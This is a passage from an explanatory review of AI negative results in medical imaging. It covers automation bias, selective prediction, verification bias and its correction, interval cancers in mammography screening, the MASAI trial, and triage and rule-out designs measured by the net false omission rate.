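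Some doctors in *A Qualitative Analysis of the Needs and Experiences of Hospital-based Clinicians*, an interview study that included staff in Ireland, said they would open a scan only to check something in the report. They can catch a doubtful statement this way, but an omission gives them no reason to look. The error can then spread to other documents. In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?*, a French survey, 55.7% of physicians said they copied the radiologist's conclusion word for word.

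The viewing logs show that hospitals should not count on the referring doctor to catch what the AI and the radiologist have both left out. The logs date from 2010 to 2017, before AI drafts were in use, so they cannot show whether doctors now open images more or less often.

### When the AI withholds its answer

One possible remedy is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds a prediction that is likely to be wrong, indicates that it has done so, and asks the clinician to decide alone. Developers often assume that the clinician will then decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* and found that clinicians left more of the patients who needed treatment untreated.

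The study involved 259 hospital clinicians, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none. The clinicians read the history, examination findings and laboratory results, looked at a chest X-ray, and then decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

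Each clinician first handled three cases without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and 134 to see only some of them. The AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counted as a prediction that the disease was present. The screen replaced each hidden score with the message "the model defers to you".

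The researchers chose which predictions to hide by comparing them with the patients' true diagnoses, which real software could not do. They selected 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, about 90% of which were wrong. The main results cover only these 28 (95% confidence intervals in brackets):

| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Same predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
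| False negatives: needed treatment not given | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| False positives: unneeded treatment given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Hiding the predictions restored 5 of the 12 percentage points of lost accuracy, and the remaining shortfall was not statistically significant. The false-positive rate returned almost to baseline. But the false-negative rate stayed about as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, and significantly higher than without AI (p < 0.05).

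Clinicians' false negatives suggest that they took the absence of an AI prediction as a negative result. When a patient has a disease and the AI is wrong, its prediction is a low score that wrongly indicates no disease. Clinicians withheld needed treatment about as often after the message "the model defers to you" as after predictions that were mostly wrong in this way.

The rate of unneeded treatment (false positives) was 41% with AI and 40% without it, though it should have fallen if clinicians took the absence of an AI finding to mean "no disease". Nurse practitioners and physician assistants did show the expected pattern: their false positives fell from 36% to 28%, and their false negatives rose from 31% to 41%. Among physicians, both rates rose. These subgroup estimates are very imprecise, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance.

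All the clinicians in the group with hidden predictions had read an explanation of the message and, before continuing, had to select the statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that some may still not have fully understood it. They also suggest that the displayed scores drew attention away from the hidden ones. If the AI gives pneumonia a high score and defers on heart failure, the clinician may treat the pneumonia and think less about heart failure.

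Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or a change in their approach, rather than the AI, could have raised false negatives in both AI groups. This weakens the evidence that an abstaining AI causes more missed treatment than no AI. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because clinicians were randomly assigned to them. It suggests that hiding wrong predictions prevented unneeded treatment but did not reduce missed treatment.

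Experience with AI may help. False negatives were 13 percentage points higher with hidden predictions than without AI among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, but only 2 points higher among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the smaller increase.

This online survey asked about treatment, and none of the decisions affected a patient. Most participants were hospital doctors or other ward clinicians, not radiologists, and the X-ray was only one part of each case. A radiologist searching an image for anything abnormal may respond differently from a clinician answering three set questions. In ordinary imaging work, missing AI output may be even easier to misread, because a missing mark or sentence often comes with no message that the decision is left to the reader.

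## How does unequal checking distort the AI's measured accuracy?

Patients whose scans the AI flags often have further tests, but those it clears usually don't. Abnormalities that both the AI and the clinician miss are therefore often absent from the data researchers use to measure the AI's accuracy. The resulting error, called verification bias, makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* found that verification bias was the most frequent bias in studies of thyroid nodules, because pathologists had generally examined only the nodules that surgeons removed.

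### A worked example

Suppose an AI analyses 10,000 scans, 100 of which show disease. It flags 500 scans, including 80 of the diseased ones, and clears 9,500, including the other 20, so its sensitivity is 80%. Doctors then give a definitive test to every patient with a flagged scan and to a random 10% of those with cleared scans.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all checked | 80 | 420 | 500 |
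| Cleared and checked | 2 | 948 | 950 |
| Cleared, never checked | 18 | 8,532 | 8,550 |

Nobody knows how many patients in the last row have the disease. Researchers who use only the checked scans count 82 diseased patients, 80 of whom the AI flagged, and report a sensitivity of 98%. They also report a specificity of 69% (948 of 1,368), when it is actually 96% (9,480 of 9,900). If doctors had checked none of the cleared scans, the measured sensitivity would have been 100%, however many cases the AI had missed.

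The distortion is easy to correct here because doctors chose the 950 cleared scans at random. Each miss among them represents ten among all the cleared scans, so the 2 misses found become an estimated 20, and sensitivity is 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%. This is a basic case of the 1983 Begg–Greenes correction, which calculates the share of checked patients who have the disease, separately for flagged and cleared scans, and applies each share to all the scans with that result.

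### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that, among scans with the same AI result, a patient's chance of being checked does not depend on whether they have the disease. Checking a random sample guarantees this, but ordinary practice does not. In PRAIM, the German screening study, readers recalled 3,067 women whose mammograms the AI had classed as normal, and 45 of them had cancer. If we treated those women as a random sample, we would estimate that the AI had cleared about 3,800 women with cancer, more than the 2,881 cancers that clinicians confirmed in the whole study. This estimate is far too high because readers recalled the women whose mammograms looked most suspicious. Without any correction, the AI's sensitivity would be calculated as 98%, which is probably too high.

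Researchers can adjust for the reasons a check was done if those reasons were recorded. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version of the correction that accounts for imaging and clinical information. But a reader may recall a woman because of a faint impression that no database records.

Even with a random sample, the correction is unreliable when it rests on very few misses. In the worked example, the sample contains two misses on average, but the number varies by chance:

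| Misses in the sample | Probability | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 89% |
| 2 | 29% | 80% |
| 3 | 19% | 73% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 67% or lower |

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which the test had a true AUC of 0.75. The AUC is the probability that a test gives a diseased person a higher score than a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When only 10% of people had a definitive check, the estimates corrected for verification bias were right on average, but the middle 95% of them ran from 0.58 to 0.86, so a single study could make the same test look almost useless or very good.

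Cronin and Vickers also found the problem in published research. A study of a self-administered test for human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer, reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, which found no missed cases. Cronin and Vickers calculate that one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. A common way of estimating uncertainty, repeatedly resampling the study's own data, would not have revealed this, because the data contained no missed cases to resample.

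### How many cleared scans to check

In the worked example, one in 475 cleared scans contains disease. The chance that a randomly chosen cleared scan is free of disease is 474/475, and the chance that *n* such scans all are is (474/475)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 1,420. A hospital would therefore have to check about 1,420 cleared scans to have a 95% chance of finding even one miss. (If it drew them all from a single batch of 9,500, about 1,320 would be enough, because it would never pick the same scan twice.)

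If the hospital found one miss in 1,420 scans, that would be compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 68% to almost 100%. If it found no misses, it could be fairly confident only that sensitivity was at least 80%.

Breast screening requires larger samples because cancer is rarer. In the earlier example of 10,000 screened women, 3 of the 6,000 cleared scans contained cancer, or one in 2,000. At that rate, a programme would need to check about 6,000 cleared scans to have the same 95% chance, which limits what a local audit can establish.

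Negative results are also hard to check. A second look at the same mammogram may miss the same tumour, while a biopsy or an extra scan exposes healthy women to discomfort, cost and possible complications. Screening programmes therefore mostly rely on follow-up, waiting to see which cleared women are later diagnosed with cancer.

### Waiting for missed cancers to appear

Follow-up captures interval cancers and cancers that readers find at the next screening round. Linking screening records to a cancer registry also captures diagnoses made at other hospitals.

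The length of follow-up can greatly change an AI's measured sensitivity. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software on the past screens of 115,973 women in the UK. With the same software and threshold, sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers that the programme had found at that screen, and 54.1% when they included every cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

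The higher figure leaves out any cancer that both the software and the human readers missed, because a cancer counted as found at screening only if the readers had caught it. The wider count added 336 interval cancers and 789 cancers from the next screening round, and the software had flagged only a quarter of each group. The first human reader's sensitivity over the same 39 months was 43.7%, so the lower figure does not mean that the software was worse than a radiologist.

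The follow-up had to be this long because the UK invites women every three years and some attend late. Even then, local databases lacked some interval cancers, so Kelly and colleagues had to add known cases until each service matched its nationally reported rate. Firmer evidence that a woman was healthy requires even longer follow-up. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, counted a mammogram as cancer-free only after two more negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

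Researchers can avoid the wait by running current software on old mammograms, as Kelly and colleagues did, but the results may not carry over to today's clinics. The software would have recalled 6.5% of the women in their old data, most of whom attended in 2015 and 2016. When they ran it alongside normal screening at two services from late 2023, it initially flagged 11% to 12% of women, and they had to adjust the threshold. They attribute the increase partly to newer mammography machines.

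### Error rates with and without interval cancers

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven studies of AI working alone on a total of 447,676 screening mammograms. The studies were published between 2019 and 2022, and the pooled results come from five that used versions 1.4 to 1.7 of Transpara, so the review covers earlier systems. The software missed cancer in 0.02% of examinations with the threshold at a score of 3, and in 0.12% with the threshold at 9.

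These percentages look small because Zeng and colleagues divided the number of missed cancers by the number of all examinations, and nearly all the examinations were of healthy women. In the largest of the five studies, from Norway, the software missed 212 cancers at a threshold of 9, which is 0.17% of the examinations but 22% of the cancers.

Two of the five studies counted only cancers found at screening, while the other three also counted interval cancers. With recent versions of the software, miss rates were higher in the studies that included interval cancers. False-positive rates were lower, because when the AI flags a woman whom the readers clear, the flag counts as correct if she later develops an interval cancer. In a Spanish study in the review, the software missed 13 of 113 cancers at a threshold of 7, all of them interval cancers. If the researchers had counted only the 98 cancers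 found at screening, they would have reported a sensitivity of 100% instead of 88%.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* provides a newer and larger estimate. It tested version 2.8 of Vara's software on Norwegian data. The researchers set the threshold so that the software cleared 70% of the examinations.

| How the cancer came to light | Cancers | Cleared by the AI |
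|---|---|---|
| At screening | 5,977 | 107 (1.8%) |
| Within 24 months of screening (interval cancers) | 1,812 | 625 (34.5%) |
| Both together | 7,789 | 732 (9.4%) |

In the Norwegian data, about one in 6,700 cleared examinations contained cancer if we count only cancers found at screening, and about one in 970 if we include interval cancers. PRAIM's figure of one confirmed cancer per 7,700 AI-cleared examinations leaves out interval cancers. PRAIM used a different threshold, so we cannot simply apply the Norwegian ratio to it, but its final count of cancers in AI-cleared scans is likely to be several times higher.

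Norway's human readers had also missed the 625 interval cancers, so the 9.4% does not measure how many additional cancers a programme would miss by leaving these scans unread. The next section discusses the net false omission rate, which measures this.

Many studies still lack this kind of follow-up. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies of AI in screening programmes and named verification bias as the main limitation. They report that only seven linked negative screens to a cancer registry and that the other six counted only cancers found at screening. But they also state that eleven studies included interval cancers, so the exact number with follow-up is uncertain.

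### Cancers that were not visible at screening

Counting every interval cancer as a miss overstates the number of misses, because some were not visible on the mammogram or had not yet developed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three experienced radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers. The images were taken with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices.

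The radiologists judged that 19 of the 46 cancers (41%) had shown nothing that warranted a recall, and that another 9 had shown only non-specific signs. Ten had subtle signs that would not necessarily have led to a recall, and the remaining 8 (17%) were obvious misses. Transpara gave a low score to 19 of the 46 examinations. Twelve of these had shown nothing that warranted a recall and only one was an obvious miss, but a simple count would have treated all 19 low scores as errors by the software.

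The radiologists knew where each cancer had later appeared, which makes faint signs easier to spot. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* cites an experiment by Littlefair and colleagues in which readers who knew the outcome located significantly more abnormalities than those who did not. The share of interval cancers that a reader could realistically have caught may therefore be lower than the review suggests.

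Shorter follow-up would exclude many of the invisible cancers, since 17 of the 19 diagnoses came more than a year after screening. But it would presumably also exclude some visible cancers that were slow to cause symptoms. No cut-off separates the two groups cleanly, so short follow-up tends to overstate sensitivity and long follow-up to understate it.

Interval cancers can also make the software look better than it is. Transpara gave 27 of the 46 examinations an intermediate or high score, but its highest-scoring mark was on the cancer in only 16 of those. A study that used only the overall score would have counted the other 11 as detections, even though the highest-scoring mark was in the wrong place. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports a similar mismatch among 18 interval cancers. The AI gave 10 of them an intermediate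 or elevated score but marked the cancer in only 3.

That study also shows how the number of known misses depends on who has extra tests. Additional MRI screening of high-risk patients found nine of its 18 interval cancers. Without those scans, doctors would have found some of the nine later or not at all, and the AI would have looked more accurate.

### When the AI influences the reference standard

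To measure accuracy, researchers need a reference standard, a record of which patients have the disease. They often create one by asking experts to read the same images that the AI analysed. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for infection around the roots of teeth, found that 33 of 44 studies relied on a human reading of the same image. If a lesion does not show up on that image, the experts record the patient as healthy, and the study counts the AI's negative result as correct.

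The effect can be large. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which the same software had a sensitivity of 82.7% when the reference was a consensus reading of the X-rays, but 69.6% when it was based on CT. The CT-based figure is more relevant to a patient who wants to know whether an all-clear rules out disease, though the consensus-based figure is a fairer test of whether the software finds what anyone could have seen on the X-ray.

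The distortion is worse if the experts can see the AI's output. Suppose that experts label all 10,000 scans in the worked example with the AI's results on the screen, and that they record 10 of its 20 misses as normal because they trust its all-clears. The AI's sensitivity then appears to be 80 out of 90, or 89%, instead of 80%. A radiologist who correctly spotted those 10 cases would be scored as having raised 10 false alarms. Checking more scans in the same way would not help, because the AI's results would influence those labels too.

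Routine screening carries a similar risk. As readers rely more on the AI's negative results, they record fewer of its misses, so it appears more accurate.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how far conclusions about AI assistance depend on the reference standard. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with AI and once without, in random order and at least four weeks apart. In the AI session, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The researchers scored the answers first against the labels from the X-rays' public repository, then against the verdict of a panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists. The main analysis left out the 23 X-rays that the panel judged borderline.

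| Reference standard | X-rays scored | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| Panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

Most of the apparent benefit came from the borderline X-rays. The AI had learned from the same repository's labels, and on these X-rays it steered students towards those labels. When the researchers kept all 50 X-rays and treated the borderline cases as either all healthy or all diseased, the benefit was again not statistically significant.

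Two of the X-rays show how a reference standard can hide over-reliance. The repository and the AI both classed them as normal, but the panel saw osteoarthritis. Students had accepted the AI's answer 51 times on these images, which counted as appropriate reliance under the repository labels but as over-reliance under the panel's. The opposite happened on three X-rays that the AI had called positive and the repository negative. The panel sided with the AI, so 101 decisions changed from over-reliance to appropriate reliance.

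Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the panel was closer to the truth. Its members often disagreed before they met to agree on a verdict, and they tended to give higher grades than those in the repository. The panel also never saw the AI's output, so the experiment shows that the choice of reference standard matters, but it does not measure how much an AI influences the people who set that standard. To measure that, researchers would need comparable experts to label the same scans with and without the AI's results, and an independent test, such as a biopsy, to show which labels were right.

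## Do screening programmes that rely on AI negatives miss more cancers?

The best evidence so far suggests that they do not. In MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, women who had AI-supported screening developed slightly fewer interval cancers than those who had ordinary double reading. But this result is for the whole programme, which can find more cancers in total even if its readers find fewer of the cancers in scans the AI has cleared. Earlier software also looked promising until researchers studied it in everyday screening.

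### Older CAD in everyday screening

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three US states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven facilities that started using computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time, the main problem was false alarms rather than missed cancers. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could easily explain that (p = 0.32), and the cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

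*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covers 271 US radiologists and the years 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Because the radiologists who used CAD may have differed in skill from those who did not, Lehman and colleagues separately analysed 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and others without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. After adjustment, their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97).

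Over-reliance on the absence of CAD marks could explain this result, but other explanations are possible. Mammograms were not randomly assigned to CAD, and a radiologist may have used it in one clinic and worked without it in another, with different patients and equipment. The comparison also does not separate cancers that CAD marked from those it did not.

These studies are only indirect evidence about current systems. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, attribute the failure of older CAD partly to its many false marks and describe deep learning tools as a qualitatively different generation. Better software should produce fewer wrong all-clears, but it also gives readers more reason to believe each one, so a single wrong all-clear could do more harm than it did with CAD.

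### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. In the AI group, only mammograms that the Transpara software scored 10 had a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the interval cancers.

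| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. Because AI would save so much reading, the researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with it. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the trial's criterion. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers (p = 0.41), and the data are also compatible with an increase of 18%, or about 0.3 per 1,000 women. The trial had too few participants to reliably show a reduction,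 as the researchers acknowledge in comments quoted by Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it does not show that many fewer women were wrongly given the all-clear. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, while the published rates imply only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 in the AI group and 93 in the other). Even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, there would have been about 33 fewer. Most of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round or later, or never found. Detecting them early raises the measured sensitivity and may well help the women, since the increase was mainly in small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

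### Cancers on low-risk scans

An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women in MASAI breaks down the AI group's results by score:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low risk) | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 (high risk) | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists found six cancers on scans the software had rated low risk, about one for every 5,000 they read. So they were still examining at least some of these scans, but the table cannot show how many cancers they overlooked.

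The overall detection rate cannot show this either. At that stage, the AI group had 244 detected cancers and the double-reading group, which was almost the same size, had 203. If the radiologists had missed all six cancers found on low-risk scans, the AI group would still have had 238, or 17% more than the other group. And if two careful readers would have found 12 cancers on those scans, half of them went undetected even though the trial reported a large gain in detection.

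Interval cancers are a better test, because some of the cancers that readers overlook will cause symptoms within two years. But even this test is not sensitive enough to detect a problem confined to low-risk scans. Six more missed cancers among the first 40,000 women in the AI group correspond to about eight in the full group of 53,000. If all eight had become interval cancers, catching them at screening would have reduced the group's total from 82 to 74 and the ratio from 0.88 to about 0.8. The trial could not have reliably told these two results apart.

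In the Norwegian review of 46 interval cancers described in the previous section, Transpara had given 19 a low score. If the proportion was the same in MASAI, roughly 34 of the 82 interval cancers followed a low-risk score. By comparison, radiologists would have found about eight cancers on such scans at the interim rate. Most of the low-scoring cancers in the Norwegian review had shown nothing that warranted a recall, so the estimate does not mean that radiologists overlooked 34 visible tumours.

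Screening also found fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI group than in the control group, 31 compared with 40, although it found more invasive cancers overall. Lobular cancers can look subtle on a mammogram, so AI could plausibly miss them. However, the difference could be due to chance (ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.23), and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that does not support the idea that lobular cancers tend to receive low AI scores.

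### Why MASAI does not isolate reader behaviour

MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme, which differed in several respects. In the AI group, the score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists saw the score in the worklist and beside the images. For scores of 8 and above, they could turn on AI marks at the end of their own reading, and they had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If a radiologist dismissed one cancer because of a low score but found three others because of the marks, the trial would record a net gain of two detected cancers.

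Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to give readers "a beneficial bias". Readers who knew that cancer was rare among low-risk scans would raise fewer false alarms on them, and readers of high-risk scans would miss fewer cancers. As the signal detection example showed, a reader who becomes less willing to recall women with low scores should also miss more of the cancers among them. Fewer false alarms may be worth those extra misses, but in MASAI the total number of false alarms hardly changed (772 with AI and 765 without), so any reduction on low-risk scans must have been small or offset by more false alarms elsewhere.

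The low-risk scans also have no comparison group, because the software did not analyse the mammograms in the double-reading group during the trial. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the research team is now running the software on those mammograms. Kristina Lång, who leads the team, said this will test whether AI reduces false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones. The team is also checking which interval cancers were visible in retrospect.

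This comparison will be much fairer because it matches scans with the same AI score, but it will still compare one radiologist who saw a low score with two who did not see the score. If the single radiologist finds fewer cancers, the loss of the second reading could fully explain the difference.

Radiologists may also have changed how they read scans during the trial. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than double reading in the interim analysis but 29% more by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists became used to the software and perhaps trusted it more. More trust helps when the software flags a cancer, but could make a radiologist less careful with a scan it rates low-risk. The trial lasted 20 months and involved 16 radiologists, nearly all experienced, so its results may not hold for newer radiologists or after a decade of use.

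### Other ways to divide the reading

Programmes can give an AI negative more or less influence over what happens next:

| Design | What happens after an AI negative | Does the reader know the AI's result? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage to single reading | One radiologist reads the scan instead of two | Yes |
| AI as an independent reader | A radiologist reads the scan and can still raise a suspicion | No |
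| AI check of scans that people have cleared | The human decision stands | Not when making the first decision |
| Rule-out | Nobody reads the scan | There is no reader |

In November 2021, Denmark's Capital Region began using AI to select low-risk mammograms for reading by one radiologist instead of two. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared about 58,000 women screened in the first year with about 61,000 screened in the year before. Cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, the recall rate fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, and radiologists did a third fewer readings. Other changes between the two years could explain part of the improvement. The study also counted only cancers found at screening, so it gives little evidence of how many a single reader missed on low-risk scans.

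In ScreenTrustCAD, also in Sweden, radiologists saw the AI's results only after making their own assessments. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. Because two radiologists and the software assessed every woman's mammograms, the researchers could calculate what different combinations would have found. One radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a difference of 11 among 55,581 women.

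In this design, an AI negative cannot make the radiologist less careful, because the radiologist has not seen it. But replacing a second radiologist with AI still means missing some cancers that two radiologists would have found, because people and software miss different cancers. In their simulation on past NHS mammograms, Kelly and colleagues found that a radiologist working with an independent AI would have detected 231 cancers that two human readers had missed. The pair would also have missed 40 cancers that the two readers had detected, 35 of which the researchers classed as high risk.

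In the simulation, AI replaced one reader before arbitration, the review that settles disagreements, and arbitration readings rose by 60%. Panels might have missed some of the 231 cancers at that stage if they dismissed the AI's correct flags. This concern is realistic because consensus panels in ScreenTrustCAD gave AI flags less weight than radiologists' flags.

A French study by Tourasse and colleagues examines AI as a safety-net reader, which checks mammograms that radiologists have already classed as normal or benign (Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). If the AI also finds nothing, the woman's result stays the same, so a wrong AI negative does not override a radiologist's finding. PRAIM's alert for dismissed examinations works similarly. Radiologists could still become careless if they come to count on the later check, and the arrangement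 saves reading time only if the AI replaces a human second reader.

Ciurescu and colleagues combined three randomised or paired prospective trials and found that AI-supported reading detected 13% more cancers, but the confidence interval ran from 17% fewer to 55% more. Five non-randomised studies gave a more precise increase of 22% (8% to 37%), though Ciurescu and colleagues warn that confounding, meaning other differences between the groups, would produce this pattern. They conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. Their search ended in December 2025, just before MASAI's interval cancer results were published.

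### Leaving AI-cleared scans unread

In rule-out, the AI removes scans it judges clear before anyone reads them, so readers can neither be misled by an all-clear nor correct one. The additional harm therefore depends on how many cancers people would have found on those scans.

*Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* gives an early estimate of how many cancers would be missed. Removing examinations the AI scored 1 or 2 would have cut the number to read by 19% without losing any of the 68 cancers that screening had found. With so few cancers, that result is still compatible with a true loss of up to about 4%. Removing examinations scored 1 to 5 would have cut the number to read by 53% and lost seven cancers.

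A panel of radiologists judged six of those seven tumours to be clearly visible. Three were small, slow-growing cancers with an excellent prognosis, but another three measured 20 mm. In this case, a reader who examined the AI-cleared scans properly would have had a good chance of correcting the software's errors.

A newer Norwegian estimate is more favourable. In a retrospective study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, which Chae discusses, Moshina and colleagues estimated that using AI to select the examinations radiologists read could reduce human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that is between one and two missed cancers per 10,000 women screened.

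*How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* reports the same proportion in an older sample from the Norwegian programme, where 26 of 949 screen-detected cancers had a low-risk Transpara score. The software also gave its top score to 122 of 305 interval cancers, which human readers had missed. Reading examinations with top scores more carefully might find more cancers than rule-out misses, but a high score alone does not locate the cancer, and some of these cancers may not have been visible.

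All these figures come from past mammograms that radiologists read under ordinary conditions. In practice, radiologists would see only the most suspicious examinations, and their behaviour could change. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* reports this as an acknowledged limitation of another simulated triage study. Radiologists might be more alert if cancer were more common among the examinations they read, but they might also recall more healthy women.

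### The net false omission rate

Bernstein and colleagues have developed a way to count the cancers that rule-out would add to those that radiologists already miss. They start with the ordinary, or gross, false omission rate and subtract the cancers that radiologists had also missed when reading without AI:

*net false omission rate = (cancers the AI clears − those that radiologists also missed) ÷ scans the AI clears*

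The table applies this to the Mirai risk model at the two thresholds described at the start:

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans nobody would read | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers on those scans | 49 | 223 |
| Radiologists had also missed | 19 | 82 |
| Radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
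| Recalls of healthy women avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

At the higher threshold, rule-out would miss 141 of the 716 cancers that radiologists had found, or about 20%, and avoid 63% of their false alarms. In the Norwegian tomosynthesis study, the estimated share missed was only 2.7% for a similar reduction in reading. The two studies differed in both population and tool. Software that detects visible tumours may be better suited to rule-out than a risk model such as Mirai.

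The net rate is the right measure for comparing rule-out with existing practice, but it can make the software look more accurate than it is because it leaves out the 82 women whose cancers both the AI and the radiologists missed. Those women would still have received a wrong all-clear, so the gross rate is more relevant to a woman deciding how far to trust a negative result.

Bernstein and colleagues also consider whether radiologists might compensate by finding more of the cancers on the scans they still read. At the lower threshold, radiologists had missed 129 cancers on these scans. Finding 30% of them would add about 39 detections, more than the 30 lost. If radiologists found only 10%, they would gain 13, and the programme would miss 17 more cancers than before. Bernstein and colleagues stress that these percentages are hypothetical and that the true figure is unknown.

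At the higher threshold, radiologists had missed only 66 cancers on the remaining scans, so finding all of them would still leave the programme 75 cancers short. Even where the totals balance, the extra cancers are found in different women from those whose cancers are missed.

The calculation compares rule-out with reading by unaided radiologists. Rule-out would appear to do less harm in a clinic where readers already rely on AI negatives. In the NHS reader experiment, detection of these cancers fell from 71% to 39% when readers saw an all-clear. If it fell in the same proportion in the clinic, readers would find about 77 of the 141 cancers. Leaving the scans unread would then lose 77 cancers instead of 141, but only because over-reliance had already caused readers to miss the other 64.

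### Where an AI negative is already final

Breast screening programmes have mostly kept a human reader for every scan. The NHS programme requires two, and Kelly and colleagues note that replacing even one with AI would require new national guidelines. Bernstein and colleagues say regulators and professional societies are actively discussing rule-out, in which no human reads the examinations that AI rates as low-suspicion. The researchers quoted by AuntMinnie think this would be the most cost-efficient option, but say it needs a legal framework first.

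Eye screening went further as early as 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR to give results without a specialist's review. IDx-DR is the retinal software from the 900-person trial mentioned at the start. Patients with a negative result are told to return for another test in 12 months.

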